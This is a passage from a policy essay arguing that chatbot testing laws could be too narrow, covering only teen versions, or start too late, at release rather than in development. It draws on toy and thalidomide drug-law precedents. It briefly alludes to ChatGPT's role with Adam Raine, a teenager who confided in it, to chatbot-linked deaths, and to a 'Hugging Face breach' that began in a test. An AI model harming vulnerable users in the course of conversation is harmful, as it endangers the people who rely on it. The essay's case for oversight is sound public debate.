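The toy law is the more worrying precedent. The scandal behind it had a general cause, and Congress could easily have treated it as a general problem, but the law required outside testing only for children's products. Legislators could do the same with chatbots if companies offer a separate product for minors, as OpenAI now does with ChatGPT for Teens. Outside audits of that version would satisfy much of what parents have asked for while leaving the underlying model unaudited. If teenagers and adults used the same version, as they did when Adam Raine confided in ChatGPT, a rule for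 teenagers' chatbots would also cover the ones adults use.

Even a broad testing law might start too late in a model's development. The 1938 act applied when a company wanted to sell a drug, so it stopped thalidomide from going on sale but didn't cover the tablets that doctors gave out in trials. Congress extended drug law to the trial stage 24 years later, after thalidomide had caused a second disaster. A law that grew out of chatbot deaths would naturally apply at release, because that is when the public starts using the product, but the Hugging Face breach began in a test.
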